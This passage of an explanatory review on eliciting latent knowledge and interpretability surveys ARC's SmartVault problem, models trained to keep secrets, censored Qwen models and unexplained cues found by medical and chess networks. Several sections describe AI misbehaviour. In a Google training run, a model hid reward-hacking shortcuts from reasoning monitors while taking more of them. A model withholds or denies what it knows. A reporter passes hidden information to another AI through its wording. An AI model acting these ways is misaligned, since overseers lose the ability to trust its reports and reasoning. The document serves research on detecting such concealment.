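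Harris and colleagues also trained versions of the model with a label in each prompt describing how suggestible the judge was. When they tested these versions with a label for a judge who was not suggestible at all, the share of wrong answers the versions approved fell to an average of 21.6%. Six of the nine runs improved strongly, and three hardly improved. In the successful runs, the same model approved or rejected a false sum depending on the judge described in the prompt, without any change to its weights.

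This is useful if a developer can describe a better judge, but the model still behaves more like the human simulator than the direct translator, because its answer depends on who is judging. For the SmartVault, the developer would have to describe a judge whom no tampering could fool. The model would then have to consult the predictor's variables to work out what that judge would believe, and training on easy cases can't establish that it does.

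### Translating between two sets of concepts

The function T is hard to find because the predictor may not use human categories. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person who thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The predictor may have no variable for this and instead have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. T would then have to search the points for the diamond and pick the human category in which its coordinates fall.

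Anyone who knew both sets of variables could write this T down, but nobody chose the predictor's variables, and they may be less orderly than coordinates. Christiano and colleagues call finding the correspondence "ontology identification", where an ontology is the set of things and categories that a person or system uses to describe the world. They regard it as a crucial part of eliciting latent knowledge. The human simulator doesn't require solving this problem, since it needs only a model of how people interpret footage. If T is complicated and H is simple, a preference for simple patterns would favour the human simulator, which reverses the argument for optimism.

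The same difficulty affects probe training and working versions of the reporter, such as activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, which put a model's activations into words.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately ask about "objective properties of the outside world", such as the state of the diamond and the camera, and not about the AI's goals or honesty. People can reject a plan when the answer to "Does the video show what is really happening?" is no, even if they don't understand how the tampering works or anything else about the AI. The human simulator need not intend to mislead. It could give false answers because training selected a procedure that matched human judgements, and whether that counts as deception depends on the definition.

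### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for training methods that would produce a direct translator. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000 in awards, including 32 main prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. ARC found a counterexample to each of the main approaches, including those that won.

The human simulator gives identical answers whenever the footage is identical, even if the diamond is safe in one case and stolen in the other. One approach is therefore to reward reporters during training when their answers change with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could earn that reward without being any more truthful, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that the footage allows.

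Training could also penalise answers that change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. Suppose that in a series of robberies, thieves raise a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera. This takes one second in the first robbery, and the time halves with each robbery until, in the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The human simulator reports the theft nine times and then abruptly reports that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator gives nearly the same answer throughout. But a small change in the world is hard to define. A predictor might describe the world in sentences, where adding "not" hardly changes the sentence but reverses its meaning. The direct translator's answers would then change abruptly too.

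Several entrants proposed training the reporter to give answers that help another AI with some task, on the theory that true answers are the most useful. ARC replied that a reporter could pass information to the other AI through its choice of wording, or through arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check.

Though numerous, these counterexamples don't show how often training would produce a human simulator, because ARC treats a method as a failure if it would fail in any world the researchers find plausible, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues defend this standard by arguing that a method that can't handle a tidy Bayes net is unlikely to do better with a real, messy model. In 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year, but in 2026 Harris and colleagues still presented the problem as a reason for new training methods.

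Harris and colleagues say that recent evidence makes the gap an empirical matter. They cite three studies, but one of them, the label-free probing work of Burns and colleagues, is weak support because its method often finds something other than truth. Models whose training is known to have discouraged certain answers are more informative.

### Models that researchers trained to withhold

The early experiments deliberately created a gap between what a model knows and what it reports. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then tested whether a probe could still find the right answer when the model gave the wrong one.

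Probes on the middle layers recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if the model's own answers had an AUC of 0.95 in truthful contexts and 0.15 in untruthful ones, a probe that recovered 89% of that gap would reach about 0.86 in the untruthful contexts. So training the model to answer wrongly did not remove the information needed to answer correctly. The model still had to answer correctly whenever "Bob" was absent, which helps explain why the information remained.

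A model could also use a fact constantly and be trained only to deny having it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds of model like this:

- A model that gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says the word. The word itself did not appear in its training data, so the model had to infer it from about 300 example conversations full of hints.
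- A model that follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, for example to reply in Polish, but does not reveal what the instruction says.
- A model that gives advice suited to a user of one gender but, when asked, replies that it has no information about the user's gender.

In each case the training data combined examples that required the secret with examples of users trying and failing to extract it. The researchers then checked that the models used their secrets. For instance, they asked the gender model to choose between two answers when the right choice depended on the user's gender and the question gave no clue to it. The trained models did about as well as ordinary models given the secret in the prompt, while ordinary models without it scored at or near chance. This is much better evidence that models use what they know than most studies of hidden knowledge provide.

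Cywiński and colleagues tested various methods of extracting the secrets by giving the results to a smaller language model, the auditor, and having it guess. The most effective methods needed no access to activations. They either supplied the opening of the secret-keeping model's reply or had that model write the user's side of the conversation. With these methods, the auditor guessed the encoded instructions and the user's gender correctly over 90% of the time. The methods worked less well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that particular English word.

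Methods that read activations also helped the auditor, though less. When asked directly about the user's gender, the gender model replied that it didn't know, but its activations sometimes showed a strong signal for "female". The same methods gave the auditor almost no help with the original model, before the secret training, so the signal came from the secret rather than the question.

Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker results from activations by pointing out that a model can decline a direct question without retrieving the secret. During many of the denials, the information is then in the weights but absent from the activations. In those cases the model is not retrieving the answer and then withholding it, and the trained denial may be closer to a reflex set off by the type of question.

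In an earlier version of the study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without any unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret in general, which made the activation-reading methods look unrealistically good at finding the secret word. Adding ten times as much unrelated material as secret material reduced the effect, but each secret still came from one short round of training on a narrow subject. They warn that secrets which arise during the long training of a commercial model may be spread more widely through it and be harder to find.

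### Models that censor

Commercial models from China are a less artificial example. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 32 billion and 8 billion weights. The models often refuse to answer questions or state falsehoods on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, but they sometimes answer the same questions correctly. For example, when asked how policies in Xinjiang have affected Uyghur traditions, the larger model tends to reply that the government has always protected them, but it can also describe restrictions on religious practice and on the Uyghur language in schools.

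The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and had the 32-billion-weight model answer each one five times. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 to test them. They scored refusals in the middle of the scale, so this selection favoured questions the model answered falsely over questions it declined to answer. The results therefore apply to these selected questions and don't show how often Qwen3 gives false answers about China overall.

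To establish the correct answers, Casademunt and colleagues collected over 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored OpenAI model. They kept the facts that recurred across its answers and passed a check by a Google model. The Google model also gave each Qwen3 response an "honesty score" from 0 to 100. The score measures accuracy and completeness rather than honesty, so a model can score low because it doesn't know the answer. The researchers acknowledge that this may partly explain why the smaller model did worse.

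The table shows the main results when each response counts separately.

| Condition | 32-billion model: honesty score | 32-billion model: facts mentioned | 8-billion model: honesty score | 8-billion model: facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 42.8 | 44.9% | 17.2 | 14.1% |
| Text to continue in place of a chat | 62.9 | 53.5% | 34.8 | 29.2% |
| Examples of truthful answers in the prompt | 66.1 | 72.3% | 25.8 | 33.7% |
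| Further training on honesty in general | 52.0 | 55.4% | 40.2 | 52.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 82.0% | 94.0 | 82.0% |

Presenting the question as part of a text to continue also reduced the share of the larger model's responses that contained a false statement, from 36.6% to 16.9%. Across ten pooled responses to each question, the smaller model correctly mentioned 26% of the facts in its ordinary state and 73% after the honesty training. No method eliminated false answers or brought either model up to the level of GPT-4.1 mini.

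Neither the honesty training nor the examples in the prompts included anything about the censored topics. These methods could not have taught the models who the Tank Man was, so the facts must have come from the models themselves. The same is true of larger Chinese models. Adding truthful examples to the prompt raised the honesty score of DeepSeek-R1 from 15.3 to 76.9, and giving it a text to continue raised the score to 82.6. For a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion weights, the same two methods raised the score from 27.1 to 50.5 and 75.6, respectively.

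It is less clear that the methods worked by making the models honest. Filling the prompt with unrelated conversations also helped, as did further training on ordinary chat data unrelated to honesty. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of the best methods work by impairing the model's ability to withhold information. If so, the censorship is a fairly shallow habit tied to familiar kinds of conversation, and almost anything that makes the conversation unfamiliar will weaken it.

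The source of the false statements is also uncertain. The researchers describe the models as trained to suppress what they know, but they infer this from the models' behaviour, since they had no record of how the developers trained them. A model trained on both official Chinese accounts and foreign ones could hold the accurate information and still produce either account, depending on which seems to fit the context, without anyone having trained it to suppress anything. The success of generic chat training and unrelated examples favours suppression, because neither should make the foreign accounts fit the context better. The plain-text method gives more ambiguous evidence, because its text introduced the reply as coming from an unbiased AI. Suppression training and the model's matching of accounts to context probably both contribute to the false statements.

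### Recognising their own false answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell which of their answers were false. They excluded ambiguous responses and measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of untruthful responses that a method flags and the share of truthful responses that it does not flag. Guessing would score 50% on this measure.

| Method | 32-billion model | 8-billion model |
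|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the response | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The model judges it as if another model had written it | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The model answers a follow-up question about its own response | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| A probe on the model's activations | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The larger model was only about five points less accurate than the uncensored model at judging its own answers. So whatever produced the false statements did not stop the model from recognising them as false a moment later, as long as it was asked in a different way.

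The smaller model's answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. It flagged 95.5% of its untruthful responses when they appeared to be someone else's, but only 20.5% when asked about them in a follow-up question. In the follow-up, it also flagged 51.6% of its truthful responses as untruthful, which is why its accuracy fell below chance. Someone who used only the follow-up question would have concluded that the model couldn't tell when it had said something false.

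The researchers trained the probe on pairs of conversations in which the model gave the same reply, a true or false sentence, and only the instruction differed. One instruction asked for accurate information and the other for false information. The probe learned to tell the two apart, and it also worked, with some success, on political questions where nobody had asked for falsehoods. Casademunt and colleagues take this as evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true. A more cautious reading is that the probe detects a state that goes with giving inaccurate information. The researchers also chose the best layer and wording partly by performance on their 10 development questions, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. For the larger model, the probe wrongly flagged 43% of truthful responses.

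Unlike the main studies of hidden knowledge, this study includes an intervention. The researchers computed a direction in the activations from the same pairs of conversations. They then shifted the larger model's activations along that direction as it answered, which raised its honesty score from 42.8 to 59.5. This shows that something along that direction affects whether the model gives accurate answers, but not that the model retrieved a particular fact, such as the number of deaths at an event, and then replaced it with something else.

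Sparse autoencoders were less helpful. Most of the features they found on these questions were closely tied to words already in the text, and the researchers left the method out of their main comparison.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

In October 2026, Google reported a case in which nobody had wanted the model to withhold anything. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, where a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results.

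Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training. To estimate the effect, the company analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

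A penalty like this can backfire. Suppose a successful shortcut earns R points, and the model loses c points if it mentions the shortcut. An honest attempt earns R only if it succeeds, so on a hard problem it might earn R/10 on average. If c is large enough, honest attempts score better than shortcuts the model mentions, but they never score better than shortcuts it keeps quiet about. Training therefore encourages the model to stop mentioning the shortcut but not to stop using it.

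Google's percentages measure different things. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, the 26% rise would bring the total to 126 by the end. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, a fourfold increase, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, only about a tenth. So the 61% fall in vocabulary can't mean that the model mentioned 61% fewer shortcuts. It may have written about them more briefly, or used words that the count did not include.

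Google has some evidence against the explanation that the model discussed the shortcuts less because they had become routine. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer see the reasoning, the amount of shortcut-related language stayed roughly constant. Practice alone would presumably have reduced it in both runs. But this was one small run that Google examined after the fact, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a full-scale model.

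Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, pointed out this passage of Google's report and a related result. An earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but nobody knew this when it was released because no test for it existed yet.

### How artificial each case is

Training worked against saying something in all four cases, but the developers' intentions and the evidence differ.

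| Case | What training discouraged | Did anyone want the gap? | Evidence that the model has or uses the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirky models | Correct answers when "Bob" appears | Yes, for research | Probes find it; correct answers without "Bob" |
| Secret-keeping models | Stating the secret | Yes, for research | Success at tasks that require the secret |
| Censored models | Accurate answers on certain topics, apparently | Probably, for political reasons | Correct answers under other conditions; one intervention |
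| Google's training run | Mentioning shortcuts in written reasoning | No | The shortcuts appear in the solutions |

The quirky models are the most artificial, since a single name switches the errors on and off, which no commercial developer would want. The secret-keeping models are somewhat more realistic because they must use the information while denying it, but researchers chose each secret in advance and added it to a finished model. The censored models are real products, although the researchers selected questions on which one of them did badly. Google's run is the closest to an ordinary mistake and matters most to people worried about accidental concealment, but it has the least published detail.

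The SmartVault differs from all of them in how the gap arises. Its trainers reward the reporter for agreeing with people who don't know about the tampering. They never penalise it for mentioning tampering, so a developer could search the training process for rules against telling the truth, find none and still end up with a human simulator. Of the experiments here, the one with sums by Harris and colleagues is the most similar, because its reward came partly from agreement with a user who could be wrong.

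The researchers in these experiments could also check a model's answers against the truth, which the SmartVault's owner cannot do. Mallen and colleagues knew the right answers, Cywiński and colleagues chose the secrets, and Casademunt and colleagues could look up what happened in 1989. They could therefore tell that a method had extracted the truth and not just a different answer. Christiano and colleagues were concerned with facts that no person could check, and nobody could yet measure a method's accuracy on those.

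## Regularities that models found and people had not

The owner of the SmartVault knew what to ask about, but a model can also rely on a pattern that nobody would think to ask about, because people never suspected it or have no concept for it. Such a pattern can go unreported even if training didn't discourage the model from reporting it. An image classifier or a chess program, for example, outputs only a probability or a move, so it couldn't describe the pattern.

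### Sex in photographs of the retina

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) reports that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at telling men from women in these photographs. Neural networks can do it very well. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes networks trained on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease, including sex. The networks were tested on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank, a British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American eye-screening service. In both groups, the AUC for sex was 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is chance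 and 1 is perfect.

To find the cue, Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the areas that networks weighted most heavily. Three ophthalmologists examined 100 maps for each prediction without knowing what each map was meant to explain. The maps for sex highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%. But the maps came from smaller, less accurate networks trained on the same data, so the best network may have used a different cue. A heat map also shows only where a cue is, not whether it is a matter of shape, size or colour.

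Ophthalmologists suggested explanations for how a network could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, ranging from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) trained their own network, which was right 82.9% of the time, and used it to test several ideas. One was that women's cells randomly switch off one of their two X chromosomes, which might leave a pattern in the retina that the network detects. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and so can't have this pattern, but the network classified 33 of 36 of them as female, so the researchers rejected the idea.

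They then covered parts of 120 photographs with grey squares to see which parts mattered to the network. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of them. The researchers marked the disc by hand in 15,000 photographs, but its size and position did little to separate the sexes. After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high scores, they noticed a sex difference in the angles between certain blood vessels. Yamashita and colleagues had already arrived at vessel angles from what was known about the shape of men's and women's eyes.

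Dieck and colleagues taught the vessel cue to people in an online quiz with 50 practice and 50 test photographs. The 210 people who finished it averaged 54%, the best scored around 70%, and ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. People may be bad at judging these angles by eye, so the quiz probably understates how useful the cue is. Dieck and colleagues concluded that the network also used features they had not identified.

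Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, used heat maps only as a source of hypotheses. They listed measurable properties of the retina that might differ between the sexes, tested them all on 100 photographs and retested the promising ones on 400 others. They needed the retest because, when no difference exists, about one in 20 tests will still find one by chance at the usual threshold. Five differences also appeared in the retest. In men, the area around the optic disc was darker, vessels covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the vessel network had more branches, more nodes and a greater total length.

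All five differences are small, and the largest, in the number of nodes, is 0.3 standard deviations. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a difference of d standard deviations gives an AUC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the number of nodes alone would give about 0.58. The five together would give about 0.65 if they were independent, but they probably are not, since more branches tend to mean more nodes. Even 0.65 is far below 0.97, and most of what the best network used remains unidentified in these studies.

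Some of that accuracy may not carry over to other settings. Poplin and colleagues tested on new patients, but these came from the same two sources as the training data. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a network by Korot and colleagues whose accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on outside data. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reached an AUC of only 0.80 with a mixed group of hospital patients.

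Even so, the retinal network shows that a model can use a predictive regularity that no one knows about. The photograph is the network's only input, so the network must be using something in it. This differs from the usual case of latent knowledge, because the network gives the right answer and only the basis for it is missing.

### Race in X-rays

A similar result with X-rays caused more concern. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists can't do from an X-ray. The researchers treat race as a social category, not a biological one. The networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, and 0.96 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from other hospital systems. Networks trained on mammograms, chest CT scans and X-rays of the neck and hand also predicted race well.

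To find out whether a cue explained the result, the researchers tested whether it predicted race well on its own or whether removing it made the network much worse at predicting race.

| Possible cue | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | Predict race from this alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these alone | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | Predict race from these alone | 0.61 at most |
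| Bone density | Cap the brightness of the image and retrain | 0.94–0.96 |
| One part of the image | Remove each ninth of the image in turn and retrain | 0.90–0.91 |
| One part of the image | Train on a single ninth of the image | 0.60–0.88 |

None of these cues accounted for the result. When the researchers filtered out the coarse shapes in the images and left only fine texture, the networks still performed well, although radiologists could not recognise the images as X-rays. Banerjee and colleagues could not isolate the cue, but said it might be a combination of many weak ones. Testing one candidate at a time would miss such a combination, and the small differences found in the retina suggest that it is a realistic possibility.

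The researchers also took a network trained only to detect disease, froze its weights and trained a new final layer to predict race. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. They infer that such networks are likely to pick up cues to race and use them in medical decisions. The experiment supports only the claim that the networks pick up these cues, because the new layer is a probe and the researchers did not intervene to test whether race affects a diagnosis.

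Their practical worry applies either way. If a network did use race to misdiagnose Black patients, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays could not tell. But a hospital that records patients' race can check for this by comparing the network's error rates between groups, even if nobody ever finds the cue.

### Telling a discovery from an artefact

A cue that nobody knew about may still have no scientific value. It could be an artefact of how people collected the data, or a proxy for something already known. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, trained networks on retinal photographs of 3,000 people in Qatar to predict, among other things, testosterone. The network had learned to predict sex, and men have much more testosterone than women, so the result did not show that the retina reveals hormone levels. A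 real retinal sign of testosterone would have to predict levels among men alone.

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, developed a way to make such cues visible. They trained an image generator to reproduce medical images without changing a classifier's predictions. They then adjusted the generator's internal settings one at a time and kept those that most affected the predictions. Unlike a heat map, this method produces pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as the width of a vessel. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists looked at the pairs and proposed explanations.

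For some classifiers the panel recognised ordinary medical signs, such as an enlarged heart. But a classifier that predicted low haemoglobin from photographs of the outside of the eye was sensitive to eye makeup, and one that detected abnormal chest X-rays was sensitive to underexposure. The researchers also found differences between men's and women's retinas that they could not find in the medical literature. They present these as hypotheses for others to test.

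Testing a model on data from somewhere else is the usual check, and it rules out quirks of a single clinic, but the makeup example shows a weakness in it. If the classifier works because women are more likely both to wear makeup and to have low haemoglobin, it will probably work at the next clinic too. Someone has to notice or guess the cue before anyone can rule it out.

A plausible mechanism doesn't guarantee that a conclusion is right, either. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments about medical AI, cites radical mastectomy as an example. Surgeons long preferred it because they expected removing more tissue to make the cancer less likely to return, and it took clinical trials to show that they were wrong.

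A real pattern can also be redundant. Poplin and colleagues trained a neural network to predict heart attacks and similar events within five years from retinal photographs, and it achieved an AUC of 0.70. A standard risk calculator scored 0.72, and adding the network's prediction left the score at 0.72. Only 105 of the test patients had such an event, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

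### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by studying a game, where the rules are fixed and they can check a move by playing on. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and is stronger than any person. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then uses these outputs to compare possible lines of play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many of the network's internal representations correspond to human chess concepts, although it was not trained on human games.

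Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger, chose different moves. These positions were likely to require something the program had learned late in training. For each position, they took the line of play that the search chose and several that it rejected.

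Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ its activations at the same point in a rejected line. The researchers looked for a vector v such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

A vector like this scores the preferred line at least as high as the other line at every step, so it may represent what made the preferred line better. For plans that work by avoiding something, the vector must score the preferred line no higher than the other. A vector of zeros meets both conditions, so in practice the method must require some margin. Many vectors fit, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which makes most of its entries zero.

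*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, tested the approach on concepts that people already had. Vectors for which pieces were on the board gave the right ordering on 99% of new examples, and vectors for concepts from Stockfish, another chess program, did so on 76%. When the researchers amplified known concepts in AlphaZero's activations, its moves fit those concepts better. This is good evidence that the method can find concepts AlphaZero uses, at least among familiar ones.

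Many of the new vectors were probably useless, since a vector might fit only one position. To filter them, the researchers collected other positions that satisfied the same inequalities. They chose as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This filtering eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

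The next filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and the same number from games by strong human players. In the layer they focused on, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from human games spanned 7,857. The positions themselves varied about equally. For each concept, the researchers then calculated

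novelty = (error when rebuilding v from human-game directions) − (error when rebuilding v from AlphaZero-game directions)

They repeated this with different numbers of directions and kept a concept only if the result was always positive. That removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters. The measure shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but it can't show that no player ever had the idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that any complex chess idea will resemble known ones.

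One of their puzzles shows that a "new" idea can be a combination of familiar ones, in this case provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen. White's natural move is to bring a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. This seems to waste a turn, but the advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who attempted this puzzle missed the combination.

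### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters who had held world championship titles each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

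| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small, and no grandmaster studied a different set of positions for comparison. The grandmasters may just have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for unobvious ideas. They had addressed the same problem for the student networks by training some on random AlphaZero positions, and a similar comparison for the grandmasters would have made the result much stronger.

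It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that what the puzzles for a single concept have in common isn't obvious, and they offer only rough descriptions. They avoided the problem of ontology identification by teaching through examples, so nobody had to translate AlphaZero's categories into human ones. As a result, people may now be able to find some of the moves without being able to say what idea connects them.

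### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease in blood

The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights, on human DNA and on methylation, chemical tags that affect which genes are active. Blood contains DNA fragments from dying cells, and a classifier that uses Pleiades's activations can detect Alzheimer's disease from the fragments in a blood sample. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the interpretability company Goodfire worked with Prima Mente to find out what the classifier relied on.

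Probes showed that the activations encoded both the methylation and the length of each fragment. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation, which earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's. Other scientists already used fragment length to look for cancer, but according to Goodfire nobody had systematically tried it for Alzheimer's.

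At that point the finding was about Pleiades, not the disease. To test it without the network, the researchers calculated seven statistics on fragment length for each of 354 regions of the genome. From these 2,478 candidate measurements, they kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. They fitted a simple formula to these 11, did the same for the types of measurement that earlier studies had used, and tested the formulas on 25 people from a different cohort.

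| Measurements | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably carries some information about who had the disease in this cohort. Whether it works better than methylation is much less certain, because the intervals overlap heavily.

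Goodfire also tested the combined formula on people with Parkinson's disease, where its AUC was 0.51, and suggests that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a formula that didn't transfer to new data would also score about 0.5. The main evidence that it does transfer is the result from the other Alzheimer's cohort, which again comes from 25 people.

No one yet knows why fragment length predicts the diagnosis, either. Goodfire notes that the link might reflect the disease or a confounder. For instance, if clinics had stored patients' blood for longer than that of healthy volunteers, the fragments might differ for that reason alone. Given these uncertainties, it is premature for the company's *Life Sciences* page to call the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a model of this kind.

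The same page describes a database of predictions about 4.2 million genetic variants, including whether each is likely to cause disease. The predictions could be useful to geneticists, but they aren't a new regularity until someone works out what the harmful variants have in common.

Fragment length, unlike AlphaZero's concepts, was already understood, and people could have measured it in any of these blood samples. But they could also have measured thousands of other things, and had no particular reason to start with this one. So Goodfire describes its contribution as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first. Tests on larger groups of patients are under way, and establishing a biological mechanism will take laboratory experiments.

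## How much of a model's mechanism has been explained

Goodfire's study of Alzheimer's disease explained only a small part of the Pleiades network. Estimates of how well researchers understand whole models range from being able to say what more than 90% of the parts do to having fully explained nothing larger than a toy model. They differ mainly because "explained" can mean that a simpler description reproduces the model's activations, that a person can say what each part responds to, or that someone can work out from the weights how well the model will perform.

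### What sparse autoencoders leave over

If Sae(x) is a sparse autoencoder's approximation of an activation vector x, the remainder is

e = x − Sae(x)

The usual score is the share of the variation in x that the approximation reproduces. If that share is 80%, the other 20% is unexplained. The score measures how complete the list of features is, and a list could score perfectly even if no one understood any feature on it.

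Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the remainder in three models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They collected about 247,000 activations, used 150,000 of them to fit linear formulas that predict the error from the activation, and tested the formulas on the rest. They reported that the formulas predicted about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm (its length), though results for individual autoencoders ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the norm. It is therefore easier to predict how badly an autoencoder will do on a given word than to predict what it will miss.

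The formulas predict half of the remainder but don't explain it, because they take the activations themselves as input. They show roughly where the missing information is, but not what it means. Engels and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders fail to learn whole groups of directions, some of which a longer list of features might capture.

The part that the formulas couldn't predict is more worrying because larger autoencoders may not shrink it. In the middle layers, it stayed about the same size as the lists of features grew, provided that the number of active features was fixed. Larger autoencoders also mostly failed on the same words as smaller ones. When the researchers trained new autoencoders on this part alone, the features were harder to interpret. This part can't safely be ignored, because it accounted for its full share of the drop in performance when the researchers ran the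 model on the approximations. But some of it may be error that the autoencoder itself introduces.

Engels and colleagues found ways to shrink this part of the remainder, though one shrank it only slightly. Other researchers have since questioned sparse autoencoders more broadly. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin, an independent researcher, argues that autoencoders make serious errors even when they reproduce activations well, and hypothesizes that they miss how a network combines features. *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes on a Stanford website, reports that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for methods of detecting and steering concepts in a model.

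A newer approach also relies on reconstruction but uses ordinary language instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training. But training rewards a description for allowing an accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward it for being true, so a description can score well even if it is wrong.

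Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to decompose models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned reasoning they do not write down.

### Superposition

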